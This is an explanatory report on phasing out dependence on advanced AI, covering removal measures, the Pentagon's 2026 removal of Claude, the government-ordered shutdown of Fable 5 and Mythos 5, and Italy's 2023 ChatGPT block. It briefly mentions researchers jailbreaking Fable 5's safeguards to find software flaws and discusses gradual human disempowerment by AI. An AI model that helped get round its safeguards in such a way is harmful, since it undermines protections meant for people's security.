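# Phasing out dependence on advanced AI: feasibility, sequencing and replacement

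## What depending on AI means, and the ways it could be phased out

Advanced AI systems are general-purpose models near the limit of current ability, such as the strongest versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. Governments, firms and individuals now give them work that people or older software used to do, from drafting letters to writing computer code. A phase-out is the planned removal of a technology in dated stages. Governments have phased out industrial chemicals, telephone equipment and nuclear power stations. None has phased out advanced AI, although some have forced individual models out of use for a time, and some researchers want limits that go much further. How hard a phase-out of advanced AI would be depends on how well users could manage without the systems and on what each measure takes away.

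### Use and dependence

Dependence on AI is a state in which losing a system would stop or badly degrade work for which no ready alternative exists. For example, two clinics might use the same AI model to draft letters to patients. One has kept the staff who used to write the letters, and they check the drafts. The other has dismissed the staff who could write them. If the model goes down, the first clinic's letters go out late, but the second can't send any until it hires someone or finds another product. A survey would record both clinics as users of AI, perhaps equally heavy ones, but only the second depends on it.

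The longer an AI system is unavailable, the better the alternative has to be. A fallback keeps a service going during an interruption, though perhaps less well. For the clinic, a folder of template letters might be enough. Replacement capacity means the people, machines or other systems that would do the work after the AI system is removed. After a month or two, the clinic would need a clerk. An organisation that has a fallback but no replacement capacity can therefore cope with a short interruption but not a permanent loss.

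In early September 2026, the services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the developer of the Grok models, failed at overlapping times for two to three hours. In ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, Johnny Yu of the research firm IDC argues that AI is still usually an accelerator and seldom a core component of the software it sits in. Todd Thiemann, an analyst at Omdia, uses the term "minimum viable company" for the assets and services that must be restored before a business can operate at all. A workable test of whether a business depends on an AI model could be whether the model is among those assets and services.

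### What the figures on reliance measure

In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic credits Claude with more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Anthropic does not define a "contribution" there or state how much of the code goes into service without human changes, as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out. As Claude's share rose, the company's headcount also grew, more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Claude also led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August but ran no measured part of it fully autonomously, as Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The 90% figure does not show whether the engineers could go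 back to writing the code themselves. They probably could, but far more slowly, because the daily volume of code per engineer has grown more than 45-fold since 2024.

Reliance on AI looks lighter in the wider economy. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reports the May results of a national survey series, the GenAI Adoption Tracker. They show that 45.2% of employed US adults used generative AI for work, but it accounted for only 6.3% of all work hours and saved an estimated 2.2% of them. Of these figures, the time saved comes closest to measuring what would be lost by removing AI. If every user went back to working the old way at the old speed, the country would need roughly that much extra labour. But this assumes that they could go back, which usage figures cannot establish, and a national average hides the offices where the loss would be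 far larger.

Some evidence suggests that most of them could. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, St. Louis Fed, 2026) describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". At least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80% of occupations, but at least half use it in only 40% of occupations. In most occupations, then, the majority still work without it, and the older method survives among people who do very similar jobs. Firms have mostly kept their staff too. In a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, 69% of the firms used some form of AI and over 90% reported no effect on employment between 2023 and 2025 (@IT, *AIで生産性は上がらない？*, 2026). The clinic that has dismissed its letter-writers was still unusual at the start of 2026, though staff who keep their jobs can also lose a skill they no longer practise.

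Few surveys ask AI users what they would lose without it. In one that does, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026), 78% of small businesses that use AI agree that limiting access would slow their growth, and 75% agree that it would hurt their profits. The Chamber is a business lobby with an interest in the answer. Slower growth would be a real loss, but a much less serious one than work coming to a stop.

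### The parts of an AI system

Measures against AI act on different parts of it. To train a model, a developer feeds very large amounts of text and other data through a computer program that adjusts billions of numbers, called the model's weights, until the output improves. Inference is running the finished model to do work, such as producing a letter the clinic requests. Both training and inference need AI chips, specialised processors that mostly sit in data centres. Training a leading model uses thousands of these chips for weeks or months, while a single request uses only a few for seconds.

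A model's weights are a computer file. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights on servers it controls or rents, and it sells access to the model, which it can cut off within hours. Other developers publish their weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without asking the developer's permission. Once thousands of people have downloaded the file, nobody can reliably recall it.

### Four measures that people often confuse

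Calls to "get rid of" an AI system can mean at least four things. They appear here in order of severity, measured by how much of the technology each would make unavailable to everyone.

The mildest form of phase-out is a **provider switch**, in which a user replaces one supplier's model with another's. The user keeps the capability but has to do the work of switching. The best evidence on how much work this takes covers model replacements in general, some of which will have been upgrades from the same supplier. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey by the technology outlet VentureBeat of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of those whose companies had replaced the model inside a working application during the past year, 70% said that it took a few weeks or more of extra engineering, and 36% said more than a month.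 13% said it took almost no effort. For 45%, the new model did worse, and the company had to rework the application or go back to the old model.

This is because engineers fit instructions, tools and tests to the behavior of one model. Some companies also fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own examples, and that work does not carry over to its successor. Ren Zhang of PayPal told VentureBeat that the company now fine-tunes less, partly because it has to repeat the work for each new model.

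The **withdrawal of one model** removes it from all its users, or from a whole class of them, while other models keep running. IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the US government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals. For users, this is like switching providers, except that someone else picks the date and, if the model was the strongest on the market, there may be no equal replacement. Users can fall back on a second supplier, but it can fail too. During the September outage, ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Microsoft's cloud service all had trouble on the same morning, which led to speculation about a shared cause, according to dpa-AFX's *ChatGPT, Claude And Grok Hit Outages At The Same Time* (2026).

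A **capability ceiling** is a rule that stops AI from becoming more capable but lets existing systems run. It applies to training and to the large collections of chips that training requires. Anthropic itself has called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or pause the development of the most advanced models, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports. The clinic loses nothing on the day a ceiling takes effect. The ceiling's severity, and so its place in the ranking, comes from having to bind every developer in every country and from denying everyone future improvements. It also leaves existing dependence in place. More clinics could still dismiss their letter-writers, because the models they already have are good enough for the purpose.

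**Capability removal** ends a kind of AI ability, whoever supplies it. The ability might be narrow, such as cloning voices, or as wide as everything that general-purpose models do. Users cannot switch to another supplier, so people, older software or some other technology must do the work instead. The measure must stop inference as well as training, so it has to reach every copy of the weights or the chips that could run them. Critics doubt that this can be enforced. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* calls attempts to keep AI out of the wrong hands brittle because they depend on a single chokepoint, and prefers to spread defences across society.

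### Legal power and practical ability

A statute gives a government only the legal authority to stop a system, and the government may still be unable to do it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, says effective control requires technical competence, administrative capacity and the ability to build political support, as well as legal authority.

With AI, the gap can arise in two ways. The authorities may be unable to reach what they have banned, such as downloaded weights on private machines. Or they may be able to enforce a ban but unable to accept the result, because dependence makes the ban more harmful even though they still have the legal power to impose it. For example, a health ministry could lawfully forbid AI-drafted letters from tomorrow. The order would work in a clinic that had kept its staff, but in one that had not, patients would stop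 hearing about their test results. The ministry would soon face requests for an exemption, which is permission to keep using a banned technology for a named purpose, usually because no alternative exists.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, its classic form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harms, a society must know about them and be able to change the technology. Early on, change is easy, but nobody knows enough about the harms to justify it. By the time the harms are plain, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming", in Collingridge's words as quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). The book's example is the car. In 1908 a government could easily have altered its design and use, but nobody could foresee the air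 pollution. By the time everyone could see it, whole societies had arranged themselves around driving. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains that change becomes harder because technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. The UCLA Law Review article adds a political mechanism, in which people who profit from a technology organise to defend it.

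Collingridge's remedy was to favour decisions that are easy to reverse. For the clinic, that would mean keeping a letter-writer on the payroll even though the model does the job. Croy objects that reversibility costs money, and that nobody can tell how much of it is worth paying for in the early days, when it would do the most good. The objection is fair, but it weakens as knowledge accumulates, and Croy thinks that with most technologies we are somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. History also suggests that the dilemma is not a law. *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and later cleaned them up. However, the same article places "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hard cases, and general-purpose AI fits that description rather well.

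### Reliance that nobody decided on

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) question Collingridge's assumption that somebody would still be in a position to want control, even if it had become expensive. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human work. A state that lives on taxes from its citizens' labour has a reason to keep them productive and represented, and that reason weakens if AI does the work. This can happen without anyone deciding to hand over power, because each firm that keeps humans in charge risks losing to one that does not. The resulting wealth can also buy influence over the laws that might have slowed the process. People may also stop learning a skill because they expect AI to take it over, which Kulveit and colleagues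 call "anticipatory disinvestment", so replacement capacity can begin to shrink before the AI system arrives.

This argument is about where incentives lead, and the employment figures from 2023 to 2025 do not show that the process is far advanced. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that handing work to AI does not amount to disempowerment so long as people keep effective decision rights, options for replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The dispute is over whether those safeguards would last under competitive pressure.

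### Two rules for the order of removal

A government that has decided to remove an AI system on which others depend can follow one of two rules. Under **replacement first**, the system stays until a replacement works. For example, a clinic that uses a model to write letters giving patients their results would keep it until the clinic had hired and trained people to write them. Under **removal first**, the government switches the model off on a fixed date, whether or not a replacement is ready, and the clinic has until then to find one. Supporters of replacement first point to the patients who would otherwise go without their results. Supporters of removal first reply that a clinic with a working model has little reason to pay someone to write letters, so the replacement may never be ready and the model may never be removed.

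## How the Pentagon removed Claude in 2026

In 2026 President Trump gave the US Department of Defense six months to remove Claude from its systems, although the department had no replacement ready. A day later the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the military kept using Claude in the war. The removal took a little over seven months.

### The dispute and the order

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic that it wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, replied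 that law and policy already barred both uses and that people had to trust the military, as Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports.

On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. He said that if the company refused, the department would shut it out as a security risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since a government has little reason to force a company to supply a product it considers dangerous, but they suggest that the department valued the model highly.

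At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but allowed a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of Defense. According to *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic* (Ma, 2026), the department got the extra time because Anthropic was one of the few AI companies allowed to work in classified settings. Hegseth promised a seamless move to a better service.

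Hegseth also announced that the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This label lets the department exclude a company from defence contracts, and is normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Sources differ on when the designation became formal. A Reuters report in Military Times gives 3 March, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* gives 4 March as the date of the notice to Anthropic, and CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* gives 5 March. Hegseth probably signed the designation on 3 March, and the department made it public on 5 March.

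Anthropic went to court but did not obstruct the removal. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered during the talks to help the department move off Claude, and that on 5 March he said the two sides had recently discussed a "smooth transition" in case they could not agree. Anthropic could not have removed Claude alone because it had no access to the copies running inside national security systems. The department and its contractors had to remove it one system at a time.

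### A deadline that moved

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, signed a memo dated 6 March that ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. It went out to senior leaders on 9 March. The order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors had the same 180 days to stop using Claude on defence work.

Only Davies could grant an exemption. She would consider one for mission-critical activities that directly supported national security operations and had no viable alternative, provided the applicant submitted a plan for limiting the risk. The exemption added a small replacement-first element to a removal-first order. A command with no alternative could ask to keep Claude, but one with any alternative, even a worse one, was supposed to meet the deadline. The number of exemptions Davies granted would measure the department's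 dependence on Claude better than any figure its officials have offered.

The six months Hegseth announced would have ended on 27 August, and the 180 days in Davies's first memo would have ended on 2 September. On 2 April Davies issued a second memo that restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline to 29 September, as Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* reported. The second memo was almost word for word identical to the first, except that it no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk. A week earlier, a federal judge in California had issued a preliminary injunction in Anthropic's favour, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). That may be why Davies changed the wording and reissued the order, but the department did not answer questions about it.

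The order also moved slowly down the hierarchy. The Air Force issued its own version, less than a page long, on 21 May, seven weeks after Davies's second memo. On 9 July, the Air Force Research Laboratory asked its contractors in a letter to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove the products by 1 September, leaving four weeks for paperwork. Some contractors had apparently heard earlier, but any that first learned of the deadline from this letter had less than eight weeks to comply.

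Meanwhile the department was lining up other suppliers. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the ban. On 1 May the department signed agreements to put AI on those networks with seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Reflection and SpaceX, the parent of xAI. The networks handle information up to the secret level, according to Martin (2026) in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*. The agreements did not immediately provide a working replacement, and in June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

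Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved by 10 September and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He did not explain what the 90% measured. If it was a share of systems, the last tenth could easily have included the hardest to move. On 5 October an official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, republished by MyJoyOnline). A spokesperson gave the trade publication MeriTalk the same statement. The statement to the BBC came five and a half weeks after the date Hegseth had first set.

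### Why it took so long

In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir, the defence software company that hosts Claude on secure networks, says replacing one model with another is simple. Most of the work was in approving the new model for secret material and redoing what the department had built around Claude.

When the ban began, the department had almost no approved replacement for Claude on its classified networks. Until that week, Claude was the only large language model it had cleared for them. xAI became the second company to win approval that week, but in early March Anthropic's models were still the only ones deployed there, according to CBS News. The department already had contracts for capable models from Google and OpenAI and used them for unclassified work, but it could not yet put classified material into them.

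The second problem was Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that the department uses to organise intelligence, including satellite images and drone footage. Analysts fed this data into Claude and other models to identify possible targets, and officials used the system to compile one-page briefs for their superiors. Developers had built many of Maven's prompts and automated sequences of tasks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One of Reuters' sources said Palantir therefore had to replace Claude and then rebuild parts of its own software. Companies in VentureBeat's October survey had to do similar work when they changed models, but they did not need a military security review afterwards.

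Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that such a review could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. The entire removal nevertheless took about seven months.

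Saunders had helped the military adopt chatbots and knew the process, but his figure is best read as a warning about how long full recertification could take, not as evidence of how long the department actually spent on it. The department controls its own reviews and can shorten them for something the president has ordered. The finishing date also does not show that every replacement had passed its review, because an office can obey a removal order by giving up Claude without replacing it.

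Some of the delay came from finding where Claude was used. Software companies build on each other's products, so an office may use an application for years without knowing that Claude runs inside it. Contractors had to make an inventory before they could remove anything, and Breaking Defense judged that this alone could be complex.

Other problems came after the switch. Each model makes its own kinds of mistakes, and people who had worked with Claude for months had learned which answers to double-check. Kahn, who studies automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too much), worries that people will keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. This risk matters a good deal in a system that helps choose targets, and the deadlines for the switch don't account for it.

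Claude's role in the department made it easier to remove. Kahn describes that role as closer to a chatbot than to an autonomous agent. Claude had no connection to weapons and sat on top of existing software, which could keep running without it. A model that carried out long chains of tasks across many systems would probably have taken longer to remove.

### What staff did in the meantime

Some defence companies dropped Claude within days of Hegseth's announcement, while the military kept using it until it could phase in a replacement, McNamee reported for Capital Brief. On 20 March a Marine Corps colonel said the service would not use Claude in Maven, Rozouvan and Barton reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*.

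An official told Reuters that some colleagues had gone back to doing tasks by hand in programs such as Microsoft Excel, including searches of large datasets that they used to give to Claude. The work got slower but did not stop, so the department depended on Claude less for these tasks than its attachment to the tool might suggest. Software developers complained more about losing Claude Code and the agents they had built to sift data.

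A Pentagon technologist said that some staff were deliberately delaying, or "slow-rolling", the replacement because they were still using Claude to build new workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, hoping that Anthropic and the government would settle before the six months ran out. Contractors faced a similar choice between rebuilding everything around OpenAI, Google or xAI and removing Claude in a way that let them restore it quickly.

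They had reason to think a return was possible. The department was still using the model in a war. It required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it on defence work, a contradiction that the company raised in court. In late April Trump said that Anthropic was "shaping up". A removal-first order puts pressure on people only if they believe the date will hold, and anyone who expected a settlement could save a lot of work by waiting. But one official, who thought the change wasteful, said staff were complying because nobody wanted to end a career over it.

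### Conflicting accounts of the result

Michael told reporters in September that the transition had "been great". He said the department had moved all of its Maven work off Claude months before, and that Maven's users much preferred the newer ChatGPT models to Claude and found Grok much faster than both. In March, Reuters' sources had mostly said the opposite. One contractor called Claude the best model and complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both accounts could be honest, since the models changed a great deal between March and September, but no published test supports either one.

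The BBC's sources contradicted Michael about Maven. They said Claude was still embedded in it, and that in the last week of September the department was still using the model for research, analysis, intelligence gathering and military operations against Iran. One said Pentagon employees had used Anthropic's tools, including its Mythos models, throughout the dispute. Kahn told the BBC that the time taken to remove Claude showed that such systems "are not just plug and play".

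The two accounts agree that the department was still using Claude in September, since Michael himself said that about a tenth of the work had not moved by 10 September. They conflict over whether Maven was part of that tenth. Both could be partly right if Palantir had given most users a new model months earlier while some older workflows still ran on Claude. Otherwise, the BBC's account seems somewhat more likely, because several people who knew the system gave it independently of the official who had led the dispute with Anthropic. Some of those people had left the department, though, so their knowledge may have been out of date.

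"Ceased" may also be too broad. When CNBC asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer is narrower than the October statement and leaves room for other uses. In May he had already described Mythos, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software, as a separate matter that the whole government was handling.

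Some users still felt worse off. A US official told Vincent that one job took 20 minutes with a paid Claude account at home and four hours on government systems. But the official blamed GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform, which did not let users build agents or connect a model to their email. The complaint is mainly about the software around the model, so a better platform might fix it without bringing Claude back.

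### The court rulings

The department had designated Anthropic under two statutes, so the company sued in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government's wider measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, but noted that the department was free to choose its own AI supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. Both rulings can stand because the first statute concerns sabotage by an adversary and the second covers a risk from "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains.

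Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse thought the court would probably grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). A win for Anthropic would not oblige the department to take Claude back. Michael said in October that the company's return was not up for discussion (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). During the phase-out, the lawsuits probably mattered most because they gave staff another reason to think that waiting might be worthwhile.

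### What the case can prove

Michael thought that being "solely reliant on one model" would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because any supplier can fall behind its rivals within months. His remedy was to keep several models in use. This should make the next change of provider easier, provided that the department also tests its workflows on more than one model, since a second approved model is of limited use to an office whose workflows run only on the first. Having several suppliers can also deepen the department's dependence on AI itself. An office that no longer fears losing one model has less reason to keep up the manual method, and GenAI.mil had more than 1.3 million users within five months of its launch.

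The case is good evidence that a very large organisation can give up an AI model built into important work, even when the deadline is set before the replacement is ready, while overrunning that deadline by only weeks. The deadline probably helped produce the replacements. The department had cleared two companies for classified work by the end of February and signed with seven in May. It is uncertain how much of that the deadline caused, because Google and OpenAI were already in talks about classified work when Trump gave the order.

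But the department was only switching providers, and conditions were unusually favourable. Several rivals sold models of similar ability, some of them already held defence contracts, and the old supplier had offered to help with the move. The department never had to work without advanced AI altogether. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News in March that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day in Iran, with AI doing work that used to take days of analysis. The case does not show how many it could have processed with analysts alone. The officials who went back to Excel came closest to working without AI, but only for some tasks and while the department was preparing to give them another model.

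## Models switched off by government order: Italy in 2023 and the United States in 2026

In spring 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, and on 12 June 2026 an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models worldwide. Both products were back within a month. Neither order included a transition period, and users had only hours to stop using the products, whereas the Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using Claude.

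### Why a rule about nationality shut out everyone

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general release, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners who used it to defend software against attack. Amazon researchers then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak) and got the model to identify software flaws. US officials tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. By midnight it had disabled both models for all users worldwide, as R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* recounts.

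Lutnick's directive did not order a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. It put the two models under export controls, which normally govern what American companies may send abroad, so Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national access. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that US export law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. The requirement therefore covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff, but not citizens or lawful permanent residents.

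To obey the order and keep American users, Anthropic would have had to tell the two groups apart. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. People open an account with an email address, and their internet connection shows at most which country they seem to be in, not whether they have permanent residence there. Checking business customers was harder still, because their software sends requests to the model automatically and Anthropic may not know which employee or client is behind each one. The government's letter threatened penalties for non-compliance, so the only safe course was to cut off access for all users.

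R Street calls compliance "completely impossible", which is probably too strong. Banks verify their customers' identities before opening an account, and an AI company could do something similar in a few months, but Anthropic had one evening. A partial ban can force a total shutdown when the supplier cannot separate permitted users from forbidden ones in time. A later start date might therefore have preserved access for Americans, though it would also have burdened them. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* describes a hypothetical in which global firms must decide by citizenship which lawyers may use which tools.

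The government's legal authority was uncertain. Rozenshtein thought it at least plausible, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating a model's answer as a "release" of the technology is a considerable stretch, because the user never sees the weights or source code. Anthropic objected to the order but complied within seven hours. When a model runs only on servers its developer controls, a government can stop it by pressuring one company, even if a court might later find the order unlawful.

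On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a selected group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after eighteen full days offline. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. In over 99% of cases, it blocks the technique Amazon found. It also stops more harmless coding requests than before and passes them to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Days after the return, some users complained that Fable 5's performance had worsened, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

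### What customers lost

Nobody appears to have measured what the shutdown cost. The evidence consists mainly of legal advice, one software supplier's account and a lawsuit.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. But it had been on general release for only three days, too short a time for a firm to dismiss staff or redesign its work around it. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, kept running. Most customers could go back to whatever they had used the week before.

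Some users hardly had to do anything. Cosmic, whose software runs AI agents for its customers, reported in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that it had switched every agent using Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 with "zero downtime". Cosmic was advertising its service and gave no figures on whether the agents worked as well after the switch. But when Fable 5 returned, Cosmic left the agents on Opus 4.8 unless customers chose to switch back, and it still recommended the older model for most work, so the difference was probably small for those customers. The Pentagon needed about seven months for its switch, but Cosmic's substitute came from the same supplier and did not need clearance for secret material.

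In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to search for every internal tool, sales platform and coding system that could call on either model. It warned in particular about software that automatically adopts the latest model. A company with that setting could have started using Fable 5 without anyone deciding to, then lost access three days later. The firm also told clients to check whether their contracts, testing procedures or industry regulations required a review before they moved work to a substitute.

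Opus 4.8 may not have been an adequate substitute for the hardest work. In Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, an early customer says Fable 5 made it possible to work on long programming problems that earlier models could not handle. Anthropic chose which testimonials to publish, but if this one is right, some customers lost an ability that no older Claude model could supply. They had only just gained it, however, and could presumably return to their previous methods. The loss may have mattered more to people who defend software against attack. Dozens of cybersecurity experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the ban, according to eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts*.

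The strongest claim of harm came from Legion LegalTech, an American start-up that makes software for lawyers. It sued the government on 23 June, alleging "immediate, irreparable, and existential" damage to its business, as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports. Its complaint, quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), calls Fable 5 "integral to building and operating its platform". But TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion was still integrating the model into its products when it lost access. The model was then three days old, so it is hard to see how Legion's survival could already have depended on it. Legion may have built its plans around Fable 5, which would make the shutdown a serious setback, but it also had a reason to emphasise the harm, because it was trying to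 persuade a judge to overturn the order. Its developers in Canada would probably have lost access even if Anthropic had found a way to keep serving Americans.

### The block on ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's data protection authority announced a block on ChatGPT, then about four months old, on 31 March 2023. The block took effect the next day. The authority held that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing personal data on a massive scale to train its models. It lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

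Some Italian programmers complained online that they had lost an essential part of their daily routine. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) studied whether the loss affected their work in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, using public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. They followed more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the block and four after it. They recorded whether each user did various kinds of work, such as submitting code, on each day.

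They then used a method called difference-in-differences, which in its simplest form is:

Effect of the block = (Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before)

The calculation uses the users in the other three countries to estimate what Italians would have done if they had kept ChatGPT. Anything that affected all four countries equally, such as the approach of Easter, cancels out. The result would be wrong if something else had changed in Italy alone that week, so Kreitmeir and Raschky repeated the calculation for earlier periods with no block and found no comparable pattern.

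Overall, the block had no statistically significant effect on output. About 23% of users recorded some productive work on an average day, and the estimated change was a rise of 0.6 percentage points. The only significant loss was in closing "issues", which are bug reports and requests on a programming project. The chance that a user closed one on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points from an average of 1.4%, roughly a third. This result weakened when Kreitmeir and Raschky adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested.

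Less experienced users, defined in the study as those who opened their accounts in 2017 or later, did slightly better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to record some output in the first two working days of the block, and project owners accepted more of their code. One possible reason is that ChatGPT often gave wrong answers about code and beginners did not notice. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite another team's finding that 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect, and that readers missed the errors 39% of the time. ChatGPT may also have distracted beginners. Neither explanation helps much in predicting the effect of losing a model in 2026, when Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. A beginner who lost such a model today would probably get less done.

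An earlier version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), gave a much more dramatic result. It reported that Italian programmers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days. It measured output by releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can download. The chance that a user published one on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4%. The fall appeared only among users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile, and three other measures of their activity showed no significant change. Releases recovered over the next three working days, when the effect was close to zero.

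The 2024 paper replaces this version and covers more than four times as many users, so its finding of no overall fall deserves more weight. Both results could be right if the block delayed some releases by a few days but did little to reduce the amount of work people did.

### Notice, substitutes and evasion

The authorities in both countries acted on a Friday, which probably reduced the disruption because firms had a quieter weekend to rearrange their software. Italian users had at most a day's warning, and Anthropic's customers had none, although the company already knew that officials wanted it to pause the release.

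Users in both countries could also use other AI. Programmers in Italy still had GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology, and customers in the United States had Opus 4.8 and models from Anthropic's competitors. The two cases are therefore evidence about losing one product for a few weeks, not about losing all such products. They also ended too soon to show whether firms would have hired people to do the work. The GitHub study covers only the first week of the Italian block, when many users may have been waiting for it to end.

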